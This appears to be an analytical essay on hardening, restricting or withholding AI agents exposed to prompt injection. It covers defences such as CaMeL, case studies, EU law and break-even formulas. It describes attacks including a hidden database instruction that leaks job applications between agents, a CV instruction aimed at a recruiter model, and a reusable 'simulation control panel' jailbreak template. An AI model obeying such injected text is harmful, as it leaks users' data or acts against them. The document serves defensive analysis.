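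4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each use of a tool, it checks the data against security policies.

Suppose the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss. The program reads the calendar, has the second model format the entries, and emails the result to the boss. An attacker who sent a malicious calendar invitation can change the email's contents, but can't add another email or change the recipient, because the program set the number of emails and the recipient before the second model read the invitation.

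In other tasks, the untrusted data may supply the recipient, so the policies have to prevent a leak, for example by forbidding CaMeL to send private data to anyone who doesn't already have permission to read it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model when the policies were switched off. Switching them on blocked every attack, but CaMeL then completed far fewer tasks.

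Several groups have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks involving simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, used 57 of the tasks and a stronger attacker, which rewrote each injection over six rounds after seeing how often earlier versions had worked. At most 1.8% of its attacks succeeded against CaMeL with any of five models. CaMeL also greatly reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed without an attack:

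| Model | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% |

Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for handling data it can't see. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add descriptions of the format of each tool's results. They then tested CaMeL on industrial tasks that several agents carry out together. It lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so the drop may be smaller with better planners.

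Giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't protect a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applications to a coworker. One agent fetched the applications from a database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the applications to an outside address. The coordinator never read the instruction, but its program pasted the summary into a request to a third agent that handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the applications to the attacker.

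Their solution passes instructions and data between agents separately, and the software blocks any request that mixes them. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate copy of CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with the new method. This was a fairly weak test, because the attacks were fixed in advance and none of them worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence. The new method lowered the completion rate on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points.

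Agents that operate a computer screen are harder to protect because the program has to rely on the second model's reading of it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version for such agents that adds models to check the screen. Fake cookie banners and altered pixels still fooled it. The attacker couldn't change the plan, but could make the agent misread the screen while following it.

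### Six ways to restrict an agent

CaMeL uses one of six design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend. All six are meant to prevent untrusted text that an agent has read from triggering a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get it to pick the wrong action, if the attacker is the user |
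| Plan, then execute | The model decides on its actions before it reads any outside text | Change the details of an action, such as what an email says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and can give only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the wrong answer for the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text | Corrupt the text that the second model produces |
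| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before it reads any outside text, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Hide instructions in the information that the system retrieves |

Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can use a malicious file to get that file sent to the accounts department, but they could have done that by writing an invoice. They can't use it to make the agent send the other files to anyone.

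### Where confirmation, monitoring and patching weaken

An agent can also ask for the user's approval before it does anything important. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this would prevent many attacks on an email assistant if the user pays attention, but tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Reviewing an email is much harder through a voice interface than on a screen. Even a careful reader can miss private data that an attacker has encoded in invisible characters.

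Asking users for approval less often might help them pay attention. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the example of an email listing ten jobs. An agent can ask the user to approve each job, or ask once whether to trust the email. But a user who approves the whole email also approves any hidden instructions in it. In their experiments, an agent that had the security rules and could choose between these ways of asking needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier design. They assumed that users would approve every request in a successfully completed task, so the experiments don't show whether real users would notice an attack.

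Monitoring works best against attackers who have to experiment on the real system. Evtimov and colleagues found that even attackers who knew everything about a system seldom succeeded on their first attempt. They suggest that a system stop responding after several bad inputs. For agents, David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, which may show that someone is still refining an attack.

A system that allows unlimited attempts can fail badly even if it rarely makes mistakes. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) considers a test set attack, in which the attacker submits only unaltered images. If the classifier gets 2% of them wrong, the attacker will find a mistake after 50 attempts on average, and can then submit that image repeatedly. Over 10,000 attempts, about 99.5% would succeed. To keep the success rate below 5%, the classifier would need an error rate of about one in 10,000.

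Blocking repeated images would stop this simple attack, but monitoring is much less useful if attackers can practise elsewhere, such as on their own account with the same email assistant. The victim's system may then receive only the finished attack.

Filters that look for injections have a similar weakness. Ma and colleagues tested PIGuard, a model trained to detect them. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard stopped all the benchmark's fixed attacks, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. PIGuard also removed harmless text that the agent needed, and the agent completed 44% of ordinary tasks, down from 67%.

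To catch attacks that nobody has reported, Raff and colleagues suggest having people check a random sample of the model's decisions. If the checkers find no attacks in 1,000 decisions, the owner can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.3% of the total. But a million decisions could still include nearly 3,000 attacks, and the checkers may not recognise every attack.

Fixing a model can take a long time, even after its owner knows about an attack. Evtimov and colleagues found that other software often depended on the pattern of a model's outputs. Some systems had to run the old model alongside the new one until the new one had produced enough data, so known weaknesses could remain for long periods. They recommend leaving the model unchanged and updating separate defences around it. This is faster, but attackers may learn to fool those defences too, as they did with PIGuard.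 Blocking particular phrases is even less reliable, because attackers can keep rewording an injection.

Raff and colleagues suggest that retraining every three months would also make old attacks less effective. That might discourage someone who needs months to prepare an attack, but it would do little to stop someone who can prepare and use one on the same day.

### Whether a restricted agent is still useful

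People use agents to avoid planning and supervising every step, so strict limits may remove much of the reason for having one. AgentDojo probably understates this problem, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *AgentDyn*). Li, Wen and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require such a change and include helpful instructions from outside, such as a checkout page telling customers to log in first. CaMeL and two other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent did.

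Kolluri and colleagues reply that the usual comparison is unfair. Strict rules about data can reduce task completion by up to 30% compared with undefended agents that act without asking anyone, but real products often ask for approval before important actions. When Kolluri and colleagues let both kinds of agent ask for approval, simply tracking where data came from reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5, with no loss of completed tasks. A restricted agent may therefore save the user more work than an unrestricted one that keeps asking for permission.

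Newer designs may also reduce task completion by less. ROPE allows a sensitive detail, such as the recipient of a payment, only if it can trace that detail back to the user. Ma and colleagues tested it on Li's harder tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 59.1% to 2.9%, while task completion fell from 46.7% to 43.3%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, task completion fell further, from 36.7% to 25.0%. Some of the researchers who designed ROPE also designed the test, so an independent result would be more convincing.

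The lost usefulness is also concentrated in requests that are especially dangerous to allow. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user left for outside text to decide. Without a defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user specified everything, and 87.5% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said.

An owner can therefore often keep an agent useful by giving it narrower jobs, such as sorting invoices or sending a schedule to a named person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. That doubt is most justified for an agent whose job is to carry out strangers' instructions. If a user asks the agent to follow a document exactly, software that tracks where instructions came from can't separate the ones the user would have wanted from the rest.

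## The argument for not deploying

Even after hardening and restrictions, a system may be too dangerous to run, or so limited that nobody wants it. Some security specialists think the owner should then leave the model out. Their reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Capable attackers will try to make the system fail.
2. No available defence makes their success rare enough.
3. A successful attack costs more than the application can bear.
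4. Safeguards around the model don't close the gap.
5. So the owner should not deploy the system.

All four premises have to be true of the same application. It isn't enough that language models in general are easy to fool, or that an attack on some other system would be disastrous. The argument also assumes that the alternative is safer, which the application's owner has to check separately.

### Who makes the argument

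In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared prompt injection with SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands somewhere such as a web form, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by marking part of a query as data, which the database will then never run as a command. Language models have no such setting, and predict the next token from all the text so far, whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. A job applicant could therefore hide an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

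David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program that someone can trick into using permissions they don't have themselves. Developers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but he doubts that they will ever fully fix it in a language model. If a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

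This statement is hedged and conditional. David C doesn't say which applications carry too much risk, or how much is too much. Most of his post advises people who are going to build with language models. It is a signed blog post for security professionals, so it doesn't ban anything.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier made a similar comparison with the telephone network in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls, because the network sent its own commands along the same path as people's voices. A plastic whistle from a cereal box produced the right tone. AT&T could change its tones or try to keep them secret, but it couldn't stop this kind of attack until it moved the commands to a separate channel in the 1980s. Schneier argues that we can't do the same for a language model, because much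 of its power comes from letting the text it reads change what it does.

Schneier concludes that people should think carefully before using language models where attackers may reach them, such as on the internet. In some cases he suggests using a different model. If a traffic camera uses a general-purpose language model, someone might hold up a sign telling it to ignore a particular licence plate, so a narrower vision model that can read plates may be better. He was harsher in an August 2025 blog post, *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, writing that no AI agent was secure against prompt injection and that most developers were pretending the problem didn't exist. That supports the premise about defences, but an owner could accept it and still run an agent that can do little harm.

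In June 2026, Montti (2026), in *Google DeepMind Admits Large-Scale AI Agent Deployment Is Unsafe Today*, reported remarks by a senior staff research scientist at the company, probably made on its podcast. The podcast directory moon.fm (2026) lists an episode from the day before the article, "When millions of AI agents meet", with a segment on security. The article summarises the remarks only as saying that any system at scale will naturally fail, which is a weaker claim than the one its headline attributes to DeepMind. Expecting failures is a reason to prepare for them, but it doesn't by itself mean that nobody should deploy agents.

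Google DeepMind's actions don't suggest that it wants to withhold agents either. Heaven's *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start* reports that Rohin Shah, who directs the company's safety and alignment work, thinks mass-market agents create a new class of risk when they act without human oversight and take instructions from other agents. The company's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announces up to $10 million from it and several partners for research on such problems. The month before, Google had made agents a centrepiece of its developer conference.

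### Whether strong attackers will come

Attackers are more likely to put in effort when they have something to gain. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contrasts film recommendation systems, which few people have much reason to attack, with national security systems, which have many well-funded and highly motivated adversaries.

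Some attacks also take little skill. Lohn's team altered a photograph of a Georgetown building so that an image classifier classified it as a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. They made many versions of the attack in one afternoon. Each used no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. But they had an exact copy of the classifier, which a real attacker might not have.

Most applications are somewhere between film recommendations and national security. The prompt injections found on public web pages so far have mostly been crude. But criminals have little reason to develop an attack before there is something to steal, so these examples don't show what would happen to a new agent with access to valuable accounts.

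SQL injection also took years to become a major problem. David C writes that people first described it in the 1990s, but that attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications.

The history of SQL injection also gives some support to deployment. Websites with databases were useful even while SQL injection was common, and the breaches led to better default settings. David C says that SQL injection is now rare in websites, and few people would argue that every company should have kept its database offline until it became rare. But developers could adopt a reliable fix for SQL injection, and they have none for prompt injection.

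### Whether any defence is good enough

Schneier and David C give good reasons to think that nobody can rule out prompt injection in a language model. But the argument for not deploying has to show that attacks will succeed too often for a particular application. An owner might accept one success in a million attempts if each success did little damage, but not if a single one could empty a bank account.

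Measured attack success rates vary too much to support a single decision about deployment for all systems. Even against SecPO, which held up relatively well, the most persistent attacks could succeed more than 10% of the time. An agent that reads messages from thousands of strangers would need a far lower rate if a successful attack could make it send money.

Schneier's comparison with the telephone network is also less discouraging for a whole system than for a single model. CaMeL does something similar to AT&T's fix by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. Few attacks succeeded against it, but agents using it completed far fewer tasks. The premise is therefore most convincing for an agent that has to take instructions from what it reads, and less so for one that can decide on its actions beforehand.

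Lohn was pessimistic about defences in general, writing that they might give only a short-term advantage because retraining a model takes more resources than finding a new attack. Image classifiers have become more robust since 2020, but the later experiments with Go programs mostly support his point about resources. Training a new attacker usually took far less computing than training the program it beat.

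### What a success costs, and what safeguards can save

David C suggests estimating the damage an attack could do by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. Such an attacker could do little harm through an assistant that can only read a public bus timetable, but in the worst case might bankrupt a small company through one that can delete files and pay invoices.

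The person harmed by an attack may not be the one who decided to deploy the system. If an attacker fools a model into wrongly reporting someone to the police, the company that runs the model may lose very little. The risk the company is willing to take is therefore a poor standard for how much risk is acceptable.

Safeguards can make an attack harmless even when it fools the model. Lohn discusses a sticker that makes a self-driving car misread a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The attack does damage only if the car drives into a busy junction. The car may still stop if its software expects stop signs at junctions, or if it detects crossing traffic with lasers or detects that other cars are stopping. These safeguards work as long as the attacker can't fool them too.

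Agents have fewer independent checks of this kind, so the usual safeguard is to remove permissions, but each permission removed can make an agent less useful. A bank that lets its assistant explain account statements but not move money, for example, has decided not to deploy a payment agent. Many decisions not to deploy probably apply to only one function of a product that otherwise goes ahead.

### Ad blockers and medical claims

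Ad blockers are certain to face attackers. Traditional ad blockers recognise advertisements using lists of web addresses and pieces of page code, and publishers rewrite their pages to evade these lists. Perceptual ad blockers recognise advertisements by how they look on the page, as a person would. Their designers hoped publishers would be unable to evade this method, because advertisements have to remain visible to people.

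Florian Tramèr and four co-authors tested this idea in *AdVersarial* (2019). They attacked seven ad detectors, each with a 100% success rate. Publishers have almost every advantage over ad blockers. They can download the ad blocker, study its model and test each page before publishing it, while the ad blocker has to decide almost at once. Tramèr's group concluded that perceptual ad blocking would probably replace one arms race with another that ad blockers are likely to lose.

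If the worst an ad blocker can do is miss an advertisement, the case against deploying it is weak, because that does little harm. But Tramèr and his co-authors also found more serious failures. In one attack, a Facebook user could post an altered picture that made the ad blocker remove someone else's post. An owner might reasonably release a perceptual ad blocker that sometimes misses advertisements, but not one that lets users remove each other's posts.

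Medical insurance gives attackers a financial motive. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), Finlayson and colleagues considered what might happen if American insurers required an algorithm to confirm a diagnosis before they paid for treatment. A dishonest dermatologist could alter a photograph of a harmless mole so that the insurer's model classified it as cancer and approved an operation. The researchers thought such fraud was plausible because some doctors and billing companies already choose billing codes that bring in more money than the correct ones.

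They weighed introducing strict rules early, which could delay useful systems, against waiting, which could make problems harder to fix once hospitals depended on those systems. They didn't conclude that medicine should do without these models. One of their suggestions was to store a digital fingerprint of each image when a clinic takes it, so that an investigator could check whether anyone had changed the image before it reached the model. This would catch an altered file, but not a photograph deliberately taken from a misleading angle.

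The fraud in their paper was hypothetical, and the paper didn't stop deployment. The US Food and Drug Administration has since authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. Most are used to help diagnose or treat patients rather than to decide whether to pay a claim, so their users usually have less reason to cheat.

### Scanning private phones

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photograph and compare it with fingerprints of the known images. The fingerprint was meant to stay the same after small edits to the photograph. Apple would review an account only after about 30 matches. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting program from Apple's software and produced two different pictures with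 the same fingerprint.

In October, fourteen security researchers, including Schneier, published *Bugs in Our Pockets*, which opposed such scanning partly because attackers could exploit it. With the scanner on their own phones, they could study it in private and alter illegal pictures until they no longer matched. They could also send a victim innocent-looking pictures altered to cause false matches. Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye showed in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2022) that small changes could get more than 99.9% of images past similar scanners.

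But the fourteen researchers were at least as worried about what would happen if the scanner worked. Even if it resisted attacks better, a government could order a company to add other pictures to the list, such as political ones, and everyone's phone would search for them.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it explained that scanning could give thieves new ways to steal data and could lead to wider surveillance. Attacks on the fingerprinting program therefore probably contributed to the decision, but adversarial examples were not the only reason for it.

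### Advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025 the technology advisory firm Gartner published *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, which recommended that employers stop staff from using browsers with built-in AI agents. One reason was prompt injection, in which a malicious web page could make an agent act against the user or give away passwords. Gartner also worried that the browsers would send sensitive company data to outside servers, that agents would make expensive mistakes even without an attacker, and that employees might have agents complete their compulsory security training.

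This advice is close to the argument for not deploying, although attackers are only part of the reason for it. It is easier for an employer to follow than it would be for the browsers' developers, because staff can go back to ordinary browsers and lose only some convenience. The advice applies only "for now", so it could change if the products improve.

### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable, until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the purpose more broadly as ensuring that safety and security keep pace with development. AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety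 & security* (2026) emphasises the risk that bad actors could easily misuse the models.

Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wanted the time to strengthen security and improve alignment, and said that no specific incident had caused the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The summary of Johnson's article describes the six weeks as a delay to release, but they apply to training. The separate pause on general release has no fixed length and will end when the filters are good enough.

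Attackers seem to be the main reason for the release pause. The company expects some users to try to get dangerous help from a new model, and it doesn't think its filters would stop them reliably enough. The pause fits the argument for not deploying better than Apple's decision does. The training delay fits it less well, because alignment is also about what a model might do when nobody is attacking it.

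Amodei doesn't extend the argument to all AI. Ortutay quotes him as calling a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He also wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. That would turn a conditional decision not to deploy into a legal requirement, and government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.

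### People and simpler systems can be fooled too

When Schneier asked whether anyone could ever trust an email assistant that attackers can trick, a reader of his blog replied that human assistants can be tricked too, but people trust them anyway and check their work. Schneier answered that the kinds of mistakes each makes matter, as well as how often. We have had thousands of years to learn how human assistants go wrong, while AI assistants are new and still changing.

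A successful attack is easier to reuse against models than against people. A fraudster who deceives one clerk has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious or ask a colleague. A prompt injection that fools one copy of a model is likely to fool other copies, and it may also fool different models, as many of the attacks in Gray Swan's competition did.

The model can also be safer than a person. A tired employee might pay a fake invoice that a hardened assistant would have flagged. To find out whether leaving out the assistant is safer, an owner should test the assistant, employees alone, and employees with the assistant's help on the same attacks.

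Simple rule-based systems have weaknesses too. For example, publishers rewrite their pages to get past ad blockers' lists. AT&T ran its telephone network for many years with a flaw it couldn't fully fix. Schneier uses this history as a warning, but the decision to keep the vulnerable network running could also have been reasonable. The attackers got free calls, and shutting down the network would have harmed everyone else far more.

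### The benefits of a system that is never deployed

Not deploying a system also has drawbacks, which are easy to overlook because nobody sees the benefits people would have had. If a hospital rejects a good diagnostic model because a dishonest doctor might fool it, honest doctors and their patients lose its help. The people who would have used the system may also turn to a less careful competitor's product, and then withholding it has not protected them.

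For reasons like these, Lohn rejects a general ban. He writes that using machine learning means accepting new vulnerabilities, but that systems without it have vulnerabilities too. He asks policymakers to compare the risks and benefits in each case, and recommends backup components and human oversight where the stakes are high.

This is closer to the argument for not deploying than it may seem. Lohn expects some systems to be too risky, and urges caution about using machine learning for national security against sophisticated adversaries. David C's condition also has to be applied to each system separately. Neither says that a model should be perfectly secure before anyone uses it.

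The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the owner must show that a system is safe enough or critics must show that it is too dangerous. Tests can't rule out a better attack, so a lot of uncertainty will remain, and it counts against deployment only if the owner has the burden of proof. It seems sensible to ask more of the owner when a failure would be irreversible or would mainly hurt people who never agreed to the risk. For a film recommender, a small trial could settle the question with less effort than a long argument.

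### When the attackers are people resisting surveillance

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) point out in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that some attackers have good reasons, whereas the argument so far has treated a successful attack as a harm. A facial recognition system can't tell whether a person in a mask is a protester or a bank robber, and standard security research would call both attackers. Photographers might alter pictures of a protest so that software can't identify the people in them. Someone refused credit might attack a lender's model to find out whether it uses race or gender.

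Hardening a system against attack can make things worse for the people it monitors by leading to more intrusive surveillance. Albert, Schneier and colleagues imagine a government that uses facial recognition to suppress a peaceful protest. When protesters cover their faces, the government adopts software that can recognise partly hidden ones. The protesters switch to clothing designed to fool the system, and the government uses a published toolkit to defend against that. When they try specially printed glasses, the government gives up on faces and identifies them by their irises or the way they walk.

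Albert and colleagues want companies to look at how a customer will use a system before helping to secure it. They recommend that vendors turn away customers with poor human rights records and refuse to harden systems against attacks by people such as protesters under an authoritarian government. Vendors could also design tools that record how customers use them or switch themselves off when misused. Albert and colleagues admit that voluntary measures have had limited success against abuse of commercial spyware.

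These proposals would be hard to apply to general tools. The same research that helps a government recognise masked protesters might help a bank recognise a customer wearing a scarf, and a published toolkit is available to both. Refusing to sell a complete surveillance system, or to adapt one for a particular government, is much more practical than controlling who benefits from robustness research.

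Their reasoning also leads to a different argument for not deploying, which is that if the intended use is harmful, a system that resists every attack may be the worst one to deploy. Several American cities had already banned their police from using facial recognition by the time the paper appeared. An owner who asks only whether attackers will succeed would miss this objection, so a description of the attacker should also cover whether the attacker might be justified.

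### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes a conditional duty that resembles the British advice but is legally binding. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applications, assess people's creditworthiness or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. This category would probably include the recruiter's model that David C describes, but usually not an ordinary email assistant or ad blocker.

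Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as it is in use. It has to consider the system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as unintended use that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The provider must then remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it can't remove, and give users the information they need. Any remaining risk has to be acceptable.

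Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks that extract confidential information. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, but the Act doesn't require adversarial training or set a minimum robust accuracy.

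Together, the two articles mean that a provider can't legally put a high-risk system on the market unless it can bring the residual risk down to an acceptable level. But the Act leaves much of that judgement to the provider. For most of the sensitive uses it lists, including recruitment, providers assess their own compliance. Authorities can investigate later. For a large company, fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

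These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed sensitive uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, a company that deploys a recruitment model in Europe has to decide for itself whether the risk of applicants hiding text in their CVs is acceptable.

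## Comparing hardening, redesign and non-deployment

An owner deciding whether a risk is acceptable can start by weighing the accuracy lost through hardening against the expected damage from attacks, which depends on how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. Bunzel likens a two-point loss of clean accuracy to an insurance premium that may be worth paying, but warns that a ten-point loss may make a model unusable.

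### When hardening pays for itself

Raff and colleagues compare a standard model with a hardened one by adding up the cost of each model's errors. They use these quantities:

- A is the standard model's clean accuracy.
- z is the clean accuracy that hardening gives up.
- p is the share of all inputs that are attacks.
- c_n is the cost of an ordinary error, and c_a is the cost of a successful attack.

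They assume that every attack on the standard model succeeds. Attacks have no effect on the hardened model, which gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as ordinary ones. The two models then cost the same when

c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z)

If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to

z = A · p

In their example, the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. Hardening may then lower accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points, to 94.05%. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are attacks. The standard model gets all of these wrong, plus 5% of the other 9,900, which makes 595 errors. A hardened model with 94.05% accuracy also makes 595 errors.

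Hardening must also recover the extra cost of training. If D is that cost divided by the number of predictions, hardening pays only if each error costs more than D / (Ap − z). (This result is consistent with the equation above, although one of the paper's later equations has a minus sign that contradicts that equation.) If the hardened model in the example is 94.5% accurate, it prevents 45 errors per 10,000 inputs. If it costs an extra $700,000 to train and each error costs $1, the owner needs about 156 million predictions to recover the money.

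Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building a robust model. That advice makes sense if attacks are rare and cost no more than ordinary errors. But they call the assumption of equal costs unrealistic and think a successful attack could cost orders of magnitude more, as when a fraudster moves a loan abroad.

### When some attacks still succeed

Real hardened models don't stop every attack. Suppose instead that hardening stops a share R of them. It then prevents R successes per attack and adds z errors per ordinary input, so it breaks even when

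p / (1 − p) = (c_n / c_a) · (z / R)

This formula and the figures below are new calculations, not results from the paper. The figures use data for the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench (93.68% clean accuracy, 73.71% robust accuracy) and the average ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison.

| Comparison | z | R | Break-even attack share, equal costs | Break-even attack share, attacks cost 100 times more |
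|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, against the best standard model (99.50%) | 5.82 points | 73.71% | 7.3% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-10, against RobustBench's standard model (94.78%) | 1.10 points | 73.71% | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| ImageNet, average model against the same network with standard training | 8.52 points | 46.69% | 15% | 0.18% |

Whether hardening is worthwhile depends most on how harmful a successful attack is compared with an ordinary error. If the two are equally harmful, hardening the CIFAR-10 classifier in the first row is worthwhile only if at least one input in 14 is an attack. If a successful attack is 100 times as harmful, about one in 1,300 is enough.

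The accuracy lost by choosing a hardened model also depends on which standard model it is compared with. An owner who could deploy the best standard model should count the full 5.82-point gap as a loss, even though part of it comes from a difference in design.

The calculation also assumes that every attack on the standard model succeeds. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time. In that case, R should be the difference between the two models' attack success rates. If hardening reduced the rate from 33% to 10%, R would be 23%, and the break-even share in the first row would rise from 7.3% to 20%.

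Random checks of the model's decisions can show whether attacks are common enough to justify hardening. Finding no attacks in 1,000 checks puts the attack share below about 0.3%. That is low enough to reject hardening in the first row at equal costs, but not if attacks cost 100 times more. Ruling out a share of 0.08% would require about 3,800 checks with no attacks found.

### Repeated attempts and reused attacks

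A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

In Gray Swan's competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts at the lowest rate, and a 59% chance within ten attempts at the highest.

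Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures can be too high. The Decoder reports that very strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for 100. Some tasks are probably much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably working on a hard one and is less likely to succeed on the next attempt.

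Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows the same pattern. An attacking program made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 9.26% of the attempts succeeded. It broke 31 scenarios, although it would almost certainly have broken all 40 if the attempts had been independent. When a further safeguard checked what the agent read, 2.05% of attempts succeeded and 18 scenarios broke, compared with the 39 expected from independent attempts. The number of scenarios that break under sustained attack is more useful to an owner than the success rate per attempt.

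A stronger version of the attacking program succeeded in 56.87% of attempts without the further safeguard and 12.80% with it. The tests favoured the attackers, which had trained on the same 40 scenarios. Without the further safeguard, every success was against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered whenever a filter against dangerous requests blocked the newer one. An owner therefore has to measure the success rate of attacks on the whole product, including any model that answers when a safeguard blocks the main one.

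The calculation that assumes independent attempts can be far too optimistic. Once attackers have found an input that works, they can send it again, so later attempts no longer have a 0.5% chance of success. Goodfellow points out that adversarial training doesn't prevent this, because a hardened classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input also repeats its mistakes.

Language models are less predictable, but attacks on them can still be reused effectively. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition on the models they had fooled, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Attackers used one template to tell the agent that it was in a simulation with a control panel. This template worked with minimal changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

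Suppose an attacker emails a different untested injection to each of 1,000 users of the same assistant. At a success rate of 0.5%, about five succeed. If the attacker first tests 100 injections on a private account, they have a 39% chance of finding one that works. If that one works again half the time, sending it to all 1,000 users gives about 500 successes at once. On average, testing first gives nearly 200 successes instead of five.

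### A condition for deployment

Comparing a hardened model with a standard one doesn't show whether either is worth deploying. For that, the owner also has to consider what people would do without the system. On average, deployment is worthwhile if

V > q · s · L

- V is the value of one use compared with the best alternative, after subtracting running costs and ordinary errors.
- q is the number of attacks per use. It can be more than one, because an agent may read several malicious emails in one task.
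- s is the attack success rate.
- L is the loss from a successful attack, beyond any loss that would have happened under the alternative.

Suppose an email agent saves its user $0.10 per use, attacks succeed 0.5% of the time and each success costs $5,000. An average attack then costs $25, so the agent is worth deploying only if it faces fewer than one attack per 250 uses.

Hardening lowers s, while redesign mainly lowers L. Both may also lower V, because a hardened model may do some tasks worse and a restricted agent leaves more work to the user. The figures below are illustrative. The restricted agent drafts messages and payments but can't send them.

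| Version of the agent | V | s | L | Most attacks it can bear | Best choice when attacks are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
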